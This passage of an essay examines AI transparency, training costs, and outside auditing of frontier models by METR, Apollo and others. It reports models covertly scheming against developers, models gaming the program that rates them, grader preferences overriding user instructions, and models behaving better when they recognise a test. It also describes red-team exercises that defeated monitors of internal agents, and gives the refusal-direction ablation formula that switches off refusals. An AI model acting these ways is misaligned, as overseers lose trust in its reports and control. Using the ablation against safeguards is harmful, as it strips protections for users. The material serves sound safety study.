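No 2026 edition of the Index seems to have appeared. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a paper from November, still relies on the 2025 scores and cites the 17-point fall as a sign that companies haven't improved. A new edition might show more openness about data, because European law now requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties due from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise scores.

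The nearest thing to a successor, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), covers only models with downloadable weights. It applies the 24 indicators that concern pre-training to 41 releases from 17 model families. Fully open models averaged 16 points out of 24, and other open-weight models averaged 5. The lowest-scoring fully open model got 14 points, and the highest-scoring of the others got 10. This gap is partly a matter of definition, because publishing code and data earns points and also puts a model in the fully open group.

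Within model families, the score fell from one release to the next in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's models fell from 6 to 3 over two and a half years. The first Llama report named the model's data sources and gave the proportion of each, which no later Llama report in the study does.

Some of these losses may not reflect real changes, because a new report lost points if it didn't say that an earlier description still applied. The criteria are also so strict that none of the 41 releases earned the point for outside access to training data, although anyone can download the data for several of them. A language model did the first round of scoring, and the second author checked the first author's decisions instead of scoring independently.

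*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of models for public offices, found a similar imbalance using different criteria. Across its 39 models, documentation was 97% complete for architecture, 48% for training and data, and 12% for computing and energy. Outsiders can usually find out the architecture of a downloadable model, but much less often what data it was trained on.

### What students build in CS336

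A student can still learn how to clean data and train a network without knowing what any particular company did. Stanford's CS336 is the most complete public course on this. The lectures are on YouTube and the assignments are online. The spring 2026 version has five assignments. Stanford warns students that they will write at least ten times as much code as in other classes.

The first is to write a tokenizer, a transformer and an optimiser, and use them to train a small language model. According to Timm, who took the previous year's version as an outsider, students also change or remove parts of the network and measure the effect. This teaches them why most laboratories have settled on similar designs.

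In the second assignment, students make the model run fast. They write their own version of FlashAttention-2, a way of computing attention that suits GPUs. The obvious method stores a score for every pair of tokens, or 67 million scores for a text of 8,192 tokens, each time it runs. The GPU wastes time moving these scores in and out of its main memory, a problem that students couldn't see from the attention formula. FlashAttention works on blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never stores all the scores at once. Students also spread training over several GPUs, which have to share their corrections to the weights with each other.

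The third assignment is about predicting the results of a large training run from small ones. A common form of the rule, called a scaling law, is

penalty = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing, E is the part of the penalty that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are numbers that students estimate from small runs. If α is 0.05, a million times more computing halves the removable part of the penalty. If α is really 0.06, it removes 56%. A small error in the exponent thus grows into a noticeable error at large scale.

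In the fourth assignment, students turn raw web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into training text by filtering out rubbish and removing duplicates. In the fifth, they use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about mathematics problems. An optional part covers training for safety.

Students are allowed to ask a chatbot low-level programming questions or conceptual questions about language models, but not to have it solve the problems. The staff advise against AI autocomplete because they have found it makes it "much harder to engage deeply with the content". The rules favour the kind of use associated with good quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Timm wrote similar rules for Claude Code in advance, so that asking for a hint wouldn't produce a solution.

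### What it costs to learn

Timm spent $353.23 on rented GPUs, with $150 to $200 going to side experiments and about the same to the assignments. That total would rent one of Nvidia's B200 chips for roughly 50 to 70 hours at the prices Stanford listed in March 2026, which were $5 to $7.50 an hour. The work took Timm about 190 hours, or 16 hours a week for 12 weeks, on top of a full-time job. The first two assignments took half of that time.

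Outsiders also can't complete every assignment as written. The third depends on an API that trains models on request and is open only to Stanford's students, so Timm read papers on scaling laws and ran a few small experiments instead. The mathematics problems for the fifth had gone offline after a copyright claim, so Timm recommends a substitute.

This is one person's account, and Timm already had graduate training and a technical job. People who gave up after the tokenizer are less likely to write a review. Still, the account shows that money is a minor obstacle for someone with the right background. Time is a bigger obstacle. Liang jokes in the first lecture that students who want to get research done that quarter shouldn't take the course.

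People with less time or experience can start from small teaching implementations. The best known are by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. His nanoGPT trains a small GPT with a few hundred lines of readable code. His nanochat, from October 2025, covers every step from the tokenizer to a chat window, and he estimated that training its basic model costs about $100. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) describes a newer teaching library with a beginner's course and code that students can take apart. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have trained a model with any of these, though that number would help settle whether knowledge of how to build models is becoming rarer.

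The cost of training larger models is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The table assumes Stanford's listed GPU prices and a speed of 500 trillion useful operations a second, a cautious figure for a B200. For the two smaller models, it also assumes 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule of thumb.

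| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the 2018 GPT | 117 million | 2.3 billion | 1 | $5–7 |
| A larger student model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 67 | $330–500 |
| OLMo 2 7B, main stage | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 93,000 | $470,000–700,000 |
| An open model in training in late 2026 | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 1.4 million | $7–10 million |

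A person or small group could afford to train the first two models but not the others. These estimates are rough, and large customers pay less per hour. The estimates also cover only one successful run. IBM told the Index that its Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million. It spent $2 million of that on the final pre-training run, $4 million on preparing data, $2 million on experiments to choose settings and $2 million on the later stages of training. A student who trains one model from a finished recipe skips most of the work IBM paid for.

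### Models with everything published

Someone who can't afford a large training run can study one that others have paid for. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, announced its OLMo models in 2023 for this purpose. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the institute releases their checkpoints, training data, code and evaluations. The same paper is the source for the last model in the table, which has 535 billion weights but uses 23 billion of them for each token.

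Checkpoints let researchers watch a model learn. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which nine models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families gain abilities during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses a model's internal states at ten points in training, from one billion tokens to about four trillion, to predict human brain activity. It finds that a difference in how well the model predicts activity in the brain's two hemispheres emerges as the model becomes competent at grammar. The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model under 10 billion weights with enough checkpoints.

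Such models are a small part of what people use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Even researchers who publish all their own work may build on something undisclosed. DR Tulu, a model that searches the web to write long answers, was released with its data and code, but its developers started from an open-weight model whose pre-training data and methods are not fully public, so nobody can rebuild it from scratch.

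### How far small-scale knowledge carries

Lessons from small models can fail at larger sizes, as with the feed-forward parts, whose share of the computation rises from 44% to 80% in CS336's example. A simple count explains most of the change. Let d be the length of each token's vector and n the number of tokens in the text. In a standard layer, each token needs about

- 8d² multiplications in the feed-forward part
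- 4d² to make the queries, keys and values and combine the results
- 2nd to compare the token with the others and mix their values

The d² terms grow with the square of the model's width, while the last term grows only in proportion to the width. Comparing tokens therefore takes a smaller share of the computation in a wider model, unless the text gets longer too.

| | d | n | Feed-forward | Comparing and mixing |
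|---|---|---|---|---|
| As wide as the 2018 GPT | 768 | 2,048 | 46% | 31% |
| As wide as GPT-3 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 65% | 3% |
| As wide as GPT-3, long text | 12,288 | 100,000 | 28% | 58% |

By this count the feed-forward share cannot exceed two-thirds, so the course's 80% must come from a different design or way of counting, though the direction is the same. A student who made comparing and mixing twice as fast would save 15% of the small model's computation and might expect the same saving in a large model, where it would be about 1%.

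In the last row, the text is 100,000 tokens long, which current models routinely accept, and comparing tokens again takes the most computation. The rule that attention matters less in large models gives the wrong answer here, while doing the count gives the right answer in all three cases. Knowing how the parts work carries over to other sizes much better than experience of what helped in one small model.

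Scaling laws help predict the penalty, but a student can't work out everything about large models on paper. Some abilities don't appear at all in very small models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* leaves out Pythia models with fewer than 410 million weights because they performed too badly to study. A student with one GPU also never has to keep a training run going for weeks on thousands of chips while some of them fail.

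The later stages of training may be the hardest part to learn from outside. Students can practise reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. They can't see which tasks a frontier laboratory uses, how it checks work that has no single right answer, or what it tried and abandoned. They can learn some of this, but not all of it, from published models of moderate size.

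### Secrecy and abstraction as separate causes

An abstraction layer lets people ignore what lies beneath it, while secrecy stops them from finding out even if they want to. IBM's FORTRAN compiler hid the machine from its users, yet IBM sent every installation a full listing of how it worked. The 2025 Index includes examples of every combination for language models:

| | Company publishes a lot | Company publishes little |
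|---|---|---|
| Weights withheld | Writer's Palmyra X5 (72) | xAI's Grok 3 (14) |
| Weights downloadable | IBM's Granite 3.3 (95) | Alibaba's Qwen 3 (26) |

Companies that released their model's weights scored 50 on average, and the others scored 35. But without the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs), both groups average about 30. Users of Qwen 3 can examine every weight but don't know what text the model was trained on, while users of Palmyra X5 can find out how large its training data was and what the model cost to build, but can't examine its weights.

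OpenAI's history separates the two causes more clearly, because the layer stayed much the same while the documentation changed. Developers used both GPT-3 and GPT-4 through an API. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3, then a technical report on GPT-4 that left out its architecture and the computing used to train it. The documentation for later models is scattered across system cards, launch posts and web pages. Someone who only ever prompted GPT-3 could look up how many weights it had and where its training text came from. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-4, and the API can't be the reason.

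When a researcher has never trained a small model, the likely causes are the convenience of working at the upper layer and a lack of time, since 190 hours of study produce no papers. Secrecy can't be the reason, because the lectures, code and data are free, and the computing costs less than many conference fees.

Convenience and secrecy reinforce each other. An owner can keep a model's weights secret only because customers can use the model through an API. Secrecy also makes the lower layers less rewarding to learn, because a student who has mastered data cleaning can't check how a frontier laboratory does it without getting a job there. Researchers can use Liang's course to regain the knowledge they lost by relying on convenient tools, but the course can't cover what is in GPT-6, and even outside evaluators with private access learn only part of that.

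## Consequences for AI safety: who can examine the models

Outside evaluators test a company's models without working for the company, which has an incentive to judge them favourably. Three claims connect the feared loss of knowledge about how models work to safety. The first is that if fewer people can work with a model's internals, fewer can check what its owner reports. The second is that people who deploy models without this knowledge misjudge how they will fail. The third is that people who still have the knowledge take jobs at the companies they would need to criticise. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

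### What an evaluator can do with each kind of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify access by what the auditor can reach. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal states and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

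With text alone, an evaluator can show that a model does something dangerous but will struggle to show that it doesn't. If a model misbehaves at random in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault appears in one in 10,000 conversations with a product that has 10 million conversations a day. The fault would appear about a thousand times daily, but a thousand tests would have only about a 10% chance of catching it. An evaluator would need about 30,000 tests to reach 95%. These estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test and behave better in it, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

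With access to the weights, an auditor can run a more directed search. The auditor can keep the weights fixed and use the calculation that normally adjusts them in training to find which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few examples to test whether it has an ability that it normally refuses to use.

Training records can show whether the company unintentionally rewarded the bad behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Someone with only the finished model can't observe that change during training.

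*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic test of how much access matters. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the program that rates answers during training, including by exploiting that program's supposed biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Four teams who didn't know this then looked for the hidden objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. The result is striking, but four teams is a tiny sample. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered, though searching the data greatly helped the teams that had it.

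The timing of outside access matters as well as its depth. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints of its models before release. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the last checkpoint before release could not have caught incidents such as a 2026 breach at Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models used inside the company. Others depend on the company's monitoring and habits as much as on the model, so outsiders could not fully assess them by downloading the model.

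Companies also have models that outsiders can't use, including some stronger than the ones they sell. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, access to their most capable internal models and the full text of the models' reasoning. University researchers can't repeat that work unless the companies give them access too, even if many have the expertise.

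### METR inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic started giving a team from METR "employee-like access", the deepest so far. It announced this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and report their reasoning.

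Anthropic gave independent researchers from METR unusually generous terms. Six of them got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement at length. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

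METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix problems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

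People with access to Anthropic's own figures concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Even with the company's data they were very unsure, so Anthropic also lacks much of the information that outsiders would like to have.

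Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove *any* non-public information, a much broader right than the narrow categories announced in October would allow. The work had started two months before that announcement, so it may have run under older terms. If later reports are just as heavily redacted, that will show the October categories are not very narrow in practice.

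One disagreement shows why access to the private report mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up that its research got from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, the company's best guess was barely under two. The company suspected that this guess was too high, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible but misleading, and only someone who had read both versions could tell.

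METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The publication of that judgment suggests that Anthropic did not choose METR for its obedience.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

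Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside researchers would get the same "employee level" access there. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to passages reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

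Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, during training or internal use, and is examining whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

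The publication terms differ from one arrangement to the next:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow, agreed categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
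| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether each was justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Another limit | Anthropic grants the access voluntarily | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The last cell matters most for unreleased models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce expects to examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will read only about released ones. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to cut a finding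 simply because it is unfavourable.

This falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks the company may be retreating from its commitment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are undecided.

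In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies this time, which is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but delaying a finding about how the company behaves mostly protects the company.

These arrangements support the claim about independent checks. At most tens of people get to examine a frontier model closely, and the current limit is permission rather than expertise. Even if every graduate of CS336 became an expert auditor, no more people would have access inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

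### How people misjudge the models they deploy

There is decent evidence that users misunderstand chatbots. Some scientists O'Brien interviewed, for example, took ChatGPT for a search engine. There is much less evidence that people who know more about the internals deploy models more safely. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a short video on how models work made people somewhat more careful.

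Companies that build models also misjudge the models' failures. In March 2026 a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI and reported in October that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR includes both exercises in its list of its work. The engineers who designed those systems probably knew as much about language models as the testers did, but they had lacked someone whose job was to break the systems.

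The knowledge that protects a deployer may be mostly about how the model behaves. A hospital that wants to use a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often it omits an allergy and whether long notes make this worse. It can find out by testing the model on a few thousand notes with known answers. Knowing about attention and context limits would help its staff think of testing long notes, but they could learn that from an afternoon's reading, without the expense of training a model from scratch.

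Understanding a model's internals helps more when a failure is rare or deliberate. No realistic number of test notes would reveal a fault that appears only when a patient's file contains one particular phrase. Someone would have to look for it in the weights or the training data, and the hospital would have to rely on whoever did.

### Where the experts work

Companies that train frontier models can offer experts high pay, large amounts of computing and access to the models. Universities probably find that access the hardest to match. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it believed it could do more good outside OpenAI. The purchase would have given OpenAI ownership of one of its four outside assessors.

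Experts can also be close to a company without working there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

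The point about authority seems to me unanswerable on present terms.

The concern about social ties is weaker, because METR has since published conclusions that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. Evaluators also need both expertise and independence, which are hard to combine in a small field. Much of the knowledge about frontier models can be learned only inside the companies, so a rule that barred everyone with connections there would exclude many of the people able to do the work.

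*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on non-technical subjects such as policy, up from 100. The totals add up estimated staff at known organisations, including safety teams at AI companies, so they probably miss many academics. They also don't measure how many of the 600 could examine a model's internal workings. Still, the number of technical specialists doubled in three years, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that fewer people are able to examine models.

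The evaluator METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Yet *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups are "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development and struggle even to read and answer all the safety claims that companies make. Both can be true, because even if the number of evaluators doubles, the work they are asked to do may grow faster.

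### How researchers found that Claude plans ahead

Much of the hope for better checks rests on interpretability research. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a good example of what this research can do in explaining the finding that Claude plans its words in advance.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the first line of a rhyming couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It answered with a line ending in "rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time might write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Both methods can produce the same text, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

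A single unit in the network usually doesn't help much in deciding, because it responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the feed-forward parts of the first, using about 30 million units called features. Training encouraged the second network to keep nearly all its features switched off at any moment, so many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a kind of rhyme. The researchers could then trace which active features contributed to which others, and to the next token.

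Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. That alone would be weak evidence of planning, as the misleading transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip showed, so the team intervened. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned word was helping to shape the whole line, although the team had expected to show that the model did not plan.

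### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what Claude does, because they tried mostly short prompts, published the successes, and captured only part of the computation even in those. The second network is an imperfect copy, so part of each explanation is a remainder labelled as error. The method also takes as given which words the attention part draws information from, and doesn't explain why. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a coding agent may read thousands of words.

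Those figures are more than a year old, and methods have probably improved. Companies now use interpretability in safety work. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features connected with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more in some of their tests. This finding bears on whether good test results can be trusted, and the researchers could not have made it with access only to the model's text. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, which covers monitoring and debugging training runs, suggests that OpenAI also expects practical results. Interpretability can provide useful clues, but it is still far from an account of a model complete enough to rule out a hidden fault.

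Outsiders can do interpretability only on models they can download, so a great deal depends on whether their findings hold for the others. Some findings carry over well between open-weight models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied how chat models turn down harmful requests. They took the average internal state over a set of harmful prompts, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and got a direction r. Removing that direction from every internal state x, by computing

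x − (x · r)r

with r scaled to length one, made the models largely stop refusing. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. This worked in 13 open-weight chat models from several developers, with up to 72 billion weights.

This consistency makes it likely that closed models of the same period and design had something similar. It is weaker evidence about a frontier model of late 2026, which is much larger, reasons at length before it answers and has gone through far more reinforcement learning. Only a closed model's owner, or someone the owner gives access to, can check. The result also complicates the case for opening up every model, because anyone could switch refusals off using the same calculation that helps researchers understand them.

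### What behavioural tests and a few specialists can do

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that much of what people know about unsafe behaviour came from observing models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a case from December 2024, in which the group tested six frontier models. Without having to understand the weights, it found that several were capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal against their developers' wishes, when the instructions strongly nudged them towards that goal.

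The success of behavioural testing suggests that interpretability isn't the only useful way to examine a model, but it does little to answer worries about access. Behavioural testers learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, and companies have stopped showing the full text to ordinary customers. METR and Transluce had to negotiate for it. The kind of behavioural testing that produced the best-known results is therefore also coming to require special access.

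Others reply that a few specialists can serve everyone, as they do in the rest of engineering. Drivers, for example, rely on bridge inspectors and don't need to study steel themselves. The two exercises against the companies' monitoring systems fit this view, since one or two people found new weaknesses in three weeks. So does the history of FORTRAN, where a small team kept the compiler working for thousands of users. But the FORTRAN team sent its corrections and a complete listing to every installation. METR could not share most of its best evidence, so other specialists can't find its mistakes or build on its work. The effort was also much smaller, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a person-year, and the first FORTRAN compiler took 18. Bridge inspectors also have an agreed method and standard to apply, which people examining language models lack.

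Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that AI systems, as they grow more capable, will try to escape people's control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature, because companies don't yet make claims about such risks that are precise enough for an auditor to verify. This is a reason to publish the evidence as well as the verdict, since a young science improves when many people can dispute its results.

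The complaint about lost understanding can't apply to knowledge that nobody has had yet. No one in 2018 could have explained how a model chooses a rhyme, and by 2025 a few people could, for one model and some prompts. The more plausible fear is that models are changing faster than anyone can explain them, and that the people best placed to catch up need a company's permission both to examine them and to publish what they find.
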